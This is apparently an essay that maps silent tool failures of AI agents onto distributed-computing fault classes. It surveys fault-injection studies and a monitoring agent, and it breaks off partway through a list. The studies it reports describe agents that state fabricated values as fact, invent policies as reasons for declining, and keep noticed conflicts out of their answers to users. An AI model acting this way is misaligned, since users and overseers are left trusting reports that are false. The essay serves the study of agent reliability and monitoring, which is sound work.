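# Silent failures of AI agents and the fault models of distributed computing

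## Fault classes in distributed systems and what an agent can observe

A silent failure is a failure that produces no error signal that a person or program could act on. AI agents are prone to such failures because they work through other software. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as databases, file systems and web services, and reads their results until it can give an answer. A tool may return nothing, old data, or confirmation of something that never happened. If the agent bases its answer on that result, whoever reads it gets no warning.

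Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on several machines and cooperate by sending messages, have dealt with the same difficulty for more than four decades. Each machine can observe the others only through the messages they send, some of which may be late, missing or wrong. Researchers sorted component faults into classes because a remedy for one class is often useless against another. For example, waiting longer helps when a reply is slow but not when it is false. An agent that calls a tool is in the same position as a machine waiting for a message, so most of the classes apply to it directly.

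### Reply and effect

A tool call involves the model, the harness, the tool, and the outside system the tool acts on. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes the harness as the code that runs the agent's tool calls. Suppose a customer of an online shop asks for an $80 refund on an order. The model writes a call to a refund tool, with the order number and the amount. The harness reads that text and executes the call. The tool sends a request to the shop's payment system, which adds a refund to its database and replies. The harness copies the reply into the model's input, and the model then either calls another tool or writes to the customer.

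The model receives only replies from tools, not the database itself. If it calls a second tool to look up the refund, it gets another reply, which can also be wrong. The effect of an action and the reply about it are therefore separate, and either can be wrong while the other is right. Flaviu Cristian built this distinction into a classification of failures published in 1991. Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg (1994), in *Instructor's Guide for Distributed Systems*, summarise his premise that a server performs correctly only if both the change to its own data and the response to the client are correct.

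The distinction also clarifies the term "partial success", which recent work on agents uses in two ways. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), it means a reply that contains only some of the data, such as half the rows of a table. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), it means a multi-step action in which only some steps took effect. A refund that reduces the order total but never sends the money would be an example. The two cases need different remedies, because asking again may complete a truncated list, but retrying a partly completed action may repeat the steps that worked.

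### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault, which everyday speech uses interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, a programmer's mistake in refund code is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years until an order in an unusual currency activates it. The wrong amount that the program then holds in memory is an error. The payment system fails if that amount reaches the customer's account, but not if a later step overwrites it first.

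Avižienis and colleagues describe failures from several viewpoints, three of which matter here. A failure can affect the content of the service or its timing. The system can signal the failure to its users or leave it unsignaled. When a system has several users, they can all receive the same incorrect service or different versions of it.

In this taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers no service at all, but the literature on agents uses the term for what they call an unsignaled failure. A payment system that sends nothing is silent in the older sense, though any client with a clock will notice that no reply has come. The standard example in the newer sense is a system that promptly confirms a refund it never made, which is not silent in the older sense.

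### The classes in order of severity

The mildest class is the fail-stop fault. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed a processor that halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before its effects become visible. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, described three properties of such a processor: it halts instead of making a wrong change that others could see, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives the failure and stays readable, so that another machine can take over the work. Schneider acknowledged that real processors have none of these properties and that engineers can only approximate them, because with a finite amount of hardware, enough simultaneous failures will disable every mechanism for detecting errors.

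A component with a crash fault works correctly until it halts and then does nothing, with no guarantee that anyone will detect the halt. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) distinguish a fail-stop fault, after which clients can tell that the server has halted, from a "fail-silent" one, after which they do not know. Cristian's classification, as summarized by Coulouris and colleagues, further divides crashes by what happens afterwards. The server may never restart, may restart in the state it had before the crash, or may restart in its initial state with no record of what it had done, which Cristian called an amnesia-crash. An amnesia-crash is the kind that can lead to a duplicate refund, because a payment system with no record of the first $80 has no basis for refusing a second request.

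An omission fault occurs when all or part of an expected message does not arrive. The component is still running and may answer the next request normally. The UNSW notes distinguish receive omissions, where the server never gets the request, from send omissions, where it processes the request but does not send the reply. A client that requested a refund cannot tell which occurred, but the refund exists only after a send omission. A timing fault occurs when a reply arrives outside the permitted interval, usually too late but sometimes too early.

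Each class so far contains the one before it. Kuper (2020), in *Lecture Given by Lindsey Kuper on April 20th, 2020 via YouTube*, explains that a crash is the omission of every message from some moment on, and an omission is a reply that is infinitely late. A protocol that tolerates omissions must therefore also tolerate crashes. Videla (2013), in *Failure modes in distributed systems*, a programmer's notes on a textbook about real-time systems, remarks that the way more severe modes cover milder ones sounds obvious, though he had not seen it before reading about it.

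Value faults fit less neatly into that ranking. Cristian classed them as response failures, which have two subclasses. In a value failure, the server returns a wrong value. In a state-transition failure, it makes a wrong change to its own data, for example by refunding the wrong order. A wrong reply can arrive on time, so a system that tolerates any delay may have no defence against it. Value faults rank as more severe than timing faults because they are harder to detect, even though they don't include timing faults.

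The last class is Byzantine faults. The term most commonly covers any behaviour, including silence, delay, false values and conflicting messages to different recipients, so a system that tolerates Byzantine faults in this sense also tolerates all milder faults. The term also has a narrower meaning, and which remedies make sense depends on which meaning is used.

### Telling a crash from a slow reply

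The University of Porto's lecture slides *Fault Tolerance* classify a crash as fail-stop, the milder class, if clients can detect it through an announcement or a timeout, which is a limit on how long a client waits. Without an announcement, whether a crash is fail-stop therefore depends on how far clients can trust their timeouts.

In a system with no upper bound on delays, an agent's harness cannot reliably tell a crashed service from a slow one. Suppose the harness has waited 30 seconds for a payment system. It has received nothing, whether the payment system has crashed or is working through a backlog and will answer in the 31st second. A longer limit doesn't solve the problem, because a reply could still come just after it. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe what clients can detect in three kinds of system. In a synchronous system, which has known bounds on processing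 and delivery times, clients can detect omissions and late replies. In an asynchronous system, which has no such bounds, they cannot reliably detect even crashes. A partially synchronous system keeps within bounds most of the time, and detection then normally works. Tools on the public internet are at best partially synchronous.

In an asynchronous system, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of machines will reach a common decision if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, trace this impossibility to the difficulty of telling a crashed machine from a slow one. They get around it by giving each machine a failure detector, a module that keeps a list of the machines it suspects of having crashed. The module can wrongly suspect a machine and later take it off the list.

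Such a detector can offer two kinds of guarantee. Completeness limits the crashes it misses. In the strong form, every machine that crashes eventually appears on every working machine's list and stays there. Accuracy limits false alarms. In the strong form, no machine appears on any list before it crashes. Each guarantee is of little use without the other, since a detector can be complete by permanently suspecting every machine, as Chandra and Toueg point out, or accurate by never suspecting any. Because strong accuracy is difficult or impossible to achieve in many practical systems, they also define weaker versions. One requires only that some working machine is never suspected. Others require the guarantee to hold only from some unknown moment onwards. According to Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors*, designers generally regard the weaker detectors as the realistic ones because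 networks behave unpredictably.

Most failure detectors use timeouts. In the version that Chandra and Toueg sketch, every machine regularly sends an "alive" message to all the others. If a machine receives no such message from another within the time limit, it adds that machine to its list of suspects. If an "alive" message arrives later, the receiver removes the sender from the list and lengthens the limit to avoid repeating the mistake.

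A harness with a fixed 30-second limit is a crude version of this scheme, and the comparison shows two weaknesses. The first is that a false suspicion can do harm. Chandra and Toueg require that the detector's mistakes never lead to wrong results. If the detector keeps making mistakes forever, their algorithms may never finish, but no two machines will decide differently. An agent that resends the refund request whenever the limit runs out does not meet that standard, since one false suspicion can cost the shop another $80. The second weakness is that failure detectors look only for crashes, so they will not suspect a payment system that sends every "alive" message on schedule but confirms refunds it never makes.

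### One refund, class by class

Suppose the agent requests the $80 refund once and the payment system suffers a single fault. The class of the fault affects what the agent receives and what the database contains.

| Fault class | What the tool sends back | What is true in the database | What the reply reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | "Refunded $80" | One refund of $80 | There is nothing to reveal |
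| Fail-stop | A notice that the payment system has halted | No refund; the records stay readable | The fault itself |
| Crash | Nothing, to this call or later ones | No refund, or one of $80, depending on the moment of the crash | Only silence, as with a slow system |
| Omission | Nothing to this call; other calls work | No refund if the request went missing; one of $80 if the reply did | Only silence |
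| Timing | "Refunded $80", after the harness has stopped waiting | One refund of $80 | Silence at first, then lateness if the harness still accepts the reply |
| Value: wrong reply | "Refunded $80" | No refund | Nothing |
| Value: wrong state transition | "Refunded $80" | A refund of $800, or one on another customer's order | Nothing |
| Byzantine: conflicting replies | "Refunded $80" to the agent, "no refund" to the accounting program | Either | Nothing, until someone compares the messages |

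Agents rarely encounter a pure fail-stop fault. More often they encounter a refusal, such as an error message that the account lacks permission. A server that refuses a request has not halted, but the agent's situation is much the same, because the request had no effect and the agent can tell this from the reply.

Elapsed time is the only clue to a crash, an omission or a late reply, and the harness measures it, not the model. The model therefore depends on how the harness words the result. If the harness tells the model that the request timed out and the outcome is unknown, the model has an accurate account of what happened. If it says that the refund failed, it presents a guess as a fact, and in some of these cases the guess is false. If it passes on an empty result, the model may well mistake a detectable omission for an answer.

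When a reply contains a false value, the harness has no fault to report, so changing the wording of its messages doesn't help. The agent receives the same characters as it would in a run without any fault. Even a more capable model can't detect the fault by reading that reply more carefully; it needs information from another source.

### Empty, stale and falsely successful replies

Suppose the agent asks, before it pays, which refunds already exist on the order, and receives an empty list. That may be a true "none". It may also be an omission, because the search left out a record that it should have returned. The time limit is of no use here, as the reply came promptly and in good form. An agent that takes the omission for a "none" will send another $80 to a customer who already has the money. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* would class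 the second case as a silent API failure: a response that looks successful but does not answer the request. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

Stale data was correct earlier but is now out of date. Many services keep several copies of a database, and a change reaches the copies only after a delay. An agent can issue the refund, look it up a second later on a copy that has not been updated, and find nothing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* calls this delayed visibility. Its classification is debatable. The reply arrives on time, so by the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues the deviation is in content, not timing. In practice a stale read is more like a timing fault, because the agent can get the correct value by waiting, which would not help if the value had been false from the start.

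Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the function a system should perform, not by its written description. If a service complies with its specification but is still unacceptable to its users, the specification itself is faulty. A stale read that causes an agent to pay out twice can therefore be evidence of a fault even if the supplier's documentation warns of delays.

False success is the clearest of the three. The reply confirms a refund that isn't in the database, which is a value fault. Engineers sometimes call such a tool Byzantine. That is correct if the word just means "arbitrary", but it can mislead because "The Byzantine Generals Problem" used the term for components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system.

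### The two senses of "Byzantine"

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) addresses malfunctioning components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. In the paper's analogy, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of these officers, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

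With a commander and two lieutenants, one traitor can keep the loyal officers from agreeing. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports his order to the first. The first lieutenant has received the same two messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning, the second must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. With ordinary messages, whose content the sender fully controls, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

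The result surprised people when it first appeared in Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), before the Byzantine generals analogy was introduced. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. They can't, because the faulty processor can send conflicting messages to the other two. Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" in this narrow sense, for failures that different users perceive differently.

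Lectures and textbooks often use "Byzantine" in the broad sense of arbitrary behaviour of any kind. This is not wrong, since a component that may do anything may also send conflicting messages. But someone who hears that a tool is Byzantine may use an agreement protocol, which won't catch a false report that every agent receives. Suppose three agents ask the payment system about the refund, and all receive the same false "refunded $80". They exchange messages and find that they agree. This meets the requirement that all loyal parties act on the same value, and the requirement about a loyal commander does not apply because the sender is faulty. The protocol has worked as designed, but the customer has not received the money.

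Detecting a value fault requires information from outside the faulty component, such as a bank record or a separately built system that performs the same computation. Voting can help if the voters fail independently, but agents that all read the same broken tool do not, so a vote among them counts one false reply several times.

### How a fault changes class on its way to the user

Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of one component in a layered system as an external fault for the next component. That component may absorb the fault or fail in turn, and their definitions don't require the second failure to resemble the first.

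Kaynar and colleagues made tools fail in controlled ways for four agents, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the faults was a real permission error from the operating system, about as close to a fail-stop fault as a tool can produce. In 78.1% of those runs, the agent either told the user that it could not get the data or gave no result, and in 6.6% it found the right answer by another route. In the remaining 15.3%, it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In these last cases, the agent turned a signaled refusal into what was, for the user, an unsignaled value fault.

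*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of incidents in one agent system in daily use, proposes the term "fail-plausible" for this pattern, in which an error from elsewhere enters the text that the model reads and comes out as "plausible speech". The paper compares it with gray failure, in which a cloud service deteriorates while its monitoring programs report that it is healthy. In a gray failure the monitor is missing a signal, whereas a fail-plausible failure gives the human reader a false one, which the paper considers strictly worse for the observer. That seems right, at least for a user who cannot see the tool's logs and has only the agent's account to rely on.

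Remedies can also change a fault's class. Coulouris and colleagues note that repeating a request until an answer arrives masks omission failures, but may convert them into response failures if a repeated request has a further effect. In the refund example, retrying solves the problem of the lost reply but causes a second payment of $80. The reverse can happen when a check catches a wrong value and halts the work before anyone can act on it. Schneider's approximation of a fail-stop processor uses this method, with several processors running the same program and halting if their outputs disagree.

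## Tools broken on purpose: refusals compared with partial data

Researchers can test how an agent responds to a fault by causing the fault themselves and comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. Engineers call this fault injection. In an early test on language models, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a deliberately broken calculator. The calculator returned a number with a wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign, without an error message. The models tended to copy the wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification, and their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their accuracy without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of them. With the warning, GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step, went from 46% correct to 81%.

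Arithmetic errors from a tool are relatively easy to detect, because the model can do the sum itself and compare. An agent that reads a company's sales records usually has no other knowledge of the sales to check them against.

### Nine faults in a working file system

Kaynar and colleagues built a testbed, RetryRealistic, in which agents work with real files, SQLite databases, a restricted command line, and a small local web server. Its 30 tasks each need between two and seven tool calls, and each has a known answer and a planned way around the fault. The agent works normally until it makes a particular call, such as reading a certain file, which triggers the fault. Some faults are transient, with a 50% chance that each retry works, and the others are permanent.

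The four agents ran every task three times under each fault that applied to it, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the truth and marked it as correct, a fabrication or an honest failure. "Honest failure" is a generous label, since it includes runs in which the agent gave no answer. The grading seems reliable, because two other models graded the same runs and agreed on 94% of them.

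Kaynar and colleagues group the faults by persistence, but most of them also fit the classes of distributed computing.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Retrying | Closest class | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Some of the rows, or altered numbers, marked as a success | Degraded again | Omission of part of a reply; value fault if numbers change | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
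| Malformed output | Damaged content | Same damage | Value fault, often visible | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | A refusal from the operating system | Never works | Refusal, close to fail-stop | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | A notice that time ran out | Works half the time | Omission or timing fault, with a signal | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | A notice that the service is unavailable | Works half the time | Temporary refusal | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
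| Login required | A refusal from the server | Never works | Refusal, close to fail-stop | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Failed command | An error code and message | Never works | Close to fail-stop | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Not found | A notice that the item does not exist | Never works | Refusal in form, value fault in content | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | A notice that the database is busy | Works half the time | Temporary refusal | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

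A "not found" reply in the table looks like a refusal, but its content is false, because the testbed returns it for an item that the same task can normally find. The partial-data fault usually cuts rows from a result, which is an omission, but in replies from the web server it rescales the numbers, which is a value fault.

Seven of the nine faults come with an explicit error. Partial data, which comes without one, produced by far the most fabrications and was the fault most likely to lead to fabrication in each of the four agents.

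| Agent | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |

Claude Haiku found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's success rate is a poor guide to how it fails. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

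Kaynar and colleagues give an example in which a truncated read returns half the rows of a revenue table. The agent adds them correctly and reports the total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000. The missing rows hold another $16,750, so the correct total is $48,750. Whoever receives the report sees a definite figure that answers the question.

The test's design partly caused the many honest failures after permission errors. An agent can sometimes fix such an error by changing the file's permissions, but the main experiment blocked this. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the block on the same 24 tasks, DeepSeek's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

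### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more often when they gave up on a broken tool early than when they kept retrying it. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated 20.7% of the time, against 7.0% for agents that retried it three times or more. The agents that kept retrying nearly always ended by reporting honestly that they had failed.

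Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees them, doesn't retry or report a problem, and bases its answer on them.

The retry counts alone are weak evidence for this. A truncated table never visibly fails, so partial-data runs land in the low-retry group whatever the agent does, and their many fabrications raise that group's fabrication rate. Among runs where the tool refused, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Kaynar and colleagues therefore also counted how often agents repeated the faulty call when it returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs they repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Even this count includes some runs in which the fault had changed nothing, so there was no problem to notice.

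A further experiment is more convincing. On 27 tasks, Kaynar and colleagues changed only the tool's reply, keeping the tool and the timing of the fault the same.

| Reply | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| A refusal | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Agents fabricated less than half as often when the tool returned a refusal instead of partial data, so the difference came from the content of the reply. The effect varied between agents, with DeepSeek's fabrication rate falling from 25% of runs to zero and Llama-3.1-8B's from 37% to 33%.

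Honest failures hardly changed between the three replies, but the share of correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%, so the last column complicates the usual summary that refusals lead to honest failure. When there was another way to get the data, a refusal mainly caused agents to look for it, whereas agents given half a table had no reason to look.

Agents repeated the call in 55 runs, which are too few to show whether repeating it helps. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse data, suggests that this depends on whether the fault persists. A second attempt worked well when only the first reply was wrong, but when the corruption was repeated, agents kept adopting wrong answers even after checking. In RetryRealistic the partial data come back degraded each time, so an agent would have to use a different tool or source.

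### Faults with and without an error signal

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested the signal more directly in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026). Each question required one exact value, such as a bank balance, and the only tool always returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply could not support, or gave a false reason for declining, such as an invented policy. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a system prompt like those in commercial products.

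When the tool's reply carried the status "error", none of the responses were dishonest. When it carried the status "ok", the rate of dishonest responses depended on what replaced the value. It was 45.3% for a redacted value, 23.3% for a corrupted one, 18.6% for an outdated or unavailable one, 8.1% for an empty result and 3.5% for a truncated one. The figure for redaction needs some caution, because an agent that tells a customer that the balance is "[REDACTED]" counts as fabricating, even though the customer is unlikely to be deceived.

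Truncation was the least harmful silent fault in Sethi and colleagues' experiment and the most harmful fault in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. In the first, the reply breaks off before the requested value, leaving a gap where the answer should be. In the second, the agent receives a shorter table that looks complete, and can still compute a total from it. Both faults are omissions, so the fault class alone does not predict what the agent will do.

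The experiments also had different results when a tool refused a request. One had no dishonest responses, while RetryRealistic had a fabrication rate of 15.3%, probably because an agent there has other files and tools that it can use to put together a wrong answer.

Agents may notice a problem and still give a wrong answer, so Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing separately in 1,920 trials with six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Some of those reports were justified, since the test environments produce errors of their own, such as failed logins. Compared with that baseline, a wrong value raised the rate by 32 points and an explicit error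 by about 65.

Agents also miss wrong values that they could have caught by reading. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools. Its silent faults include replies that violate physics, contradict themselves or lack a required field. With no faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks. It completed 5.75% when the first call to one tool returned such a reply, although a second call would have returned good data. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate fell from 71.25% to 6.75%.

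A prompt that warned of bad data and described how to handle it raised these results to 27.75% for Claude and 43.25% for Gemini. Even with that prompt, the recovery rate was on average 37.15 percentage points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones. The gap was 53.75 points for transient faults but 20.54 for permanent ones, because agents recovered from explicit permanent faults in only 38.12% of cases.

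*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) found a similar result with seven models. Altered tool outputs did more damage than altered tool descriptions, user requests or running conditions.

In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, by contrast, agents mostly recovered. The experiment corrupted one important reply in a question-answering task and left all later replies unaltered. In 87.5% of the runs judged, the agent still reached the correct answer, mostly without mentioning the conflict. Later searches probably returned the same facts uncorrupted. If the revenue agent reads the table once and stops, it won't see any later data that could correct the error.

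### Reasoning and instructions

Kaynar and colleagues also ran their agents without chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so reasoning had turned some fabrications into honest failures rather than correct answers.

Kraishan compared three models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems less often, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed their plan more often, by 10.4 points. Both groups recovered about equally often.

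A model that notices a problem also may not tell the user. *Agents Trust Tools Too Much* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models with web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. The search test replaced the correct answer in the results with a plausible wrong one. For example, a search for Germany's chancellor returned the former chancellor Olaf Scholz instead of Friedrich Merz. The models adopted the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases, and in 56.4% of cases where they had answered the question correctly without searching.

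Only 5.3% of these answers in the search test and 1.8% in the code test came with a warning. Yang and colleagues then read the reasoning of two Qwen3 models. In more than 90% of the code runs that ended with the wrong number, the reasoning mentioned a conflict, and often it also contained the correct number, but the user saw neither. In a smaller test with 90 search questions, the leading models Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 adopted about half of the plausible wrong answers.

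Agents should not simply trust their tools less, because a model cannot tell from a single reply whether a result is surprising but true or plausible but wrong. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in which the tool's value contradicts what a model probably remembers, and the right response is to use the tool's value. A model that rejected every surprising result would do better in the experiment of Yang and colleagues but worse in this one. Memory does interfere with using the tool's result. The median rate of ignoring that result was 12.24% in finance, where models may remember an old share price, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity.

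Instructions also help less with partial data than with refusals. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. The overall fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and the rate after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%, but the rate on partial data went from 38% to 40%. An agent that believes it has the whole table has no reason to report missing data. Kraishan asked agents to check each result, and this did not improve detection either.

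Sethi and colleagues had more success when they required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Instructions to verify the reply, without the status line, reduced the rate only to 4.51% or 6.54%. Ordinary code in the harness can also read the status line. But every reply in this experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score, and the experiment does not show how often the line leads a model to reject good data. The line would probably not help with the revenue table either, since the agent would believe the retrieval had worked and write "OK".

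### The Monitor's four checks

Kaynar and colleagues tried a stronger remedy, a second agent called the Monitor. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model than any of the four agents. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each of the agent's steps and can send corrections, up to five per run. It also checks the final answer. In an early version, the Monitor simply judged whether the answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones, because the model was judging facts that it could not verify. Kaynar and colleagues replaced this judgment with four checks, the first three of which are ordinary code:

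1. The grounding check takes the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the surface check asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, the recomputation check repeats the calculation on the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the results differ. It runs before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total need not appear in any tool output.
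4. The drift check uses the language model to decide whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer and submit it once more. With the Monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. The Llama agents improved most, with the smaller one going from 19% correct to 39%. Some of their gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The recomputation check may have contributed to such losses, since it misread some tasks and rejected correct results.

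On partial data, the Monitor reduced fabrication much less, from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the drift check it did not reduce it at all. In the revenue example, the answer of $32,000 contains a value, so it does not trigger the surface check. The recomputation check adds up the rows the agent received and also gets $32,000, and the drift check finds that the agent answered the right question. All the checks compare the answer with the tool's reply, and the two agree. The Monitor's step-by-step review does not help either, because it begins only after an error and a truncated table produces none. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs.

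The Monitor looks for faults in the agent, but here the fault is in the tool. A separate count of the rows in the table would expose it. Some existing checks make such extra queries, but this Monitor does not include them.

### Does the type of fault matter more than the model?

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. They calculate that fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication between runs and the model for 3.8%, a ratio of 1.6. More than 90% of the variation is among runs with the same fault type, and among runs with the same model, and comes from such things as the task and chance. That is not unusual for a yes-or-no outcome, but it means that knowing the fault type helps little in predicting whether a single run will contain a fabrication.

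Most of the 0.061 share attributed to fault type comes from one fault, partial data. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of the 324 partial-data runs, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of that share. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6.1% to 16.4%, whereas rates for the four agents range from 5.5% to 25.9%. These results better support a narrower claim, that partial data led to far more fabrication than any other fault and that fault type mattered less among the rest.

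Kaynar and colleagues probably understate the effect of partial data, because their figures include runs in which the data was intact. Kraishan, by contrast, left out trials in which the fault never occurred. A fault occurs only if the agent makes the call that triggers it, and in 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never did. In another 84 runs, the partial-data fault occurred but changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. About 101 of the 324 partial-data runs therefore involved intact data. If agents fabricated no more often with intact data than with damaged data, their fabrication rate on damaged data was between 38% and 56%.

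Other experiments show much larger differences between models. When Yang and colleagues gave every model the same kind of plausible wrong number in a code test, Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of them and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 58.4%. Soni found that models with working tools rarely invented data, with rates between 0.13% and 2.42%, but differed greatly in other behavior. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool in 77.73% of tasks that needed none, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, never did. Two of the four agents in RetryRealistic are Llama-3.1 models, so its results may partly reflect the behavior of that family.

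Among six open-weight models in ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues found that recovery from faults improved less with model size than completion of fault-free tasks did. A tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 4.88 percentage points in recovery, compared with 17.85 points in completion. Six models are a small sample for such a trend, and newer models differ from older ones in more than size.

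## APIs that return nothing for a query they did not understand

Researchers deliberately broke the tools in these experiments, but a commercial web service can give the same kind of false reply in normal operation if a query contains a term it does not recognize. In a project called SilentProbe, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their first example is four calls to a people-search endpoint, the address at which an API accepts one kind of request. A search for vice presidents under the code "vp" returned 28,417 results, but the same search under "vice_president" returned 0. A search with no limit on company size returned 160,884 results, and a search with a size range in the wrong format returned the same number.

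All four replies were formatted as successes. None indicated that the endpoint does not recognize the term "vice_president" or that it had ignored the malformed size range.

### Why an empty reply is ambiguous

Web servers return the same text and the same standard status code, 200 for success, whether a query has no results or the server did not understand it, so the agent cannot tell which happened.

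Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. If every lookup open to the agent returns the same results with the same probabilities in two situations, the agent must be equally likely in both to act before it asks the user anything, because its behavior can depend only on what it has read. If the results differ slightly, the probabilities of acting before asking can differ by at most the total variation distance between the transcripts, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two situations give to any one set of transcripts.

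Their experiments show the same limit in recent models. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match. Across 16 tasks of this kind, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted when the search listed both records, or listed one and gave a total of two. When the search returned only the first record with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Adding a note that other records might match reduced this to under 15% whether or not a second record existed, so the agents also usually held back when there was only one match.

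The limit holds only if no other lookup can distinguish the two situations. An agent that finds no vice presidents can repeat the search without that filter. If it then gets millions of results, a misunderstanding is far more likely than a country without vice presidents. This test is less useful when a true "none" is plausible, since a customer with forty orders may well have no refunds. The server can check directly whether it understood the query, because it has the list of terms it accepts. Kaplan's 1978 paper *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* similarly argued that computer systems that answer questions in ordinary language should respond to a user's misconception when they can detect it.

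### Comparing three calls

Li and colleagues detect silent failures by comparing three calls that differ in one parameter:

1. The base call leaves the parameter out.
2. The next call gives the parameter a valid value, such as "vp".
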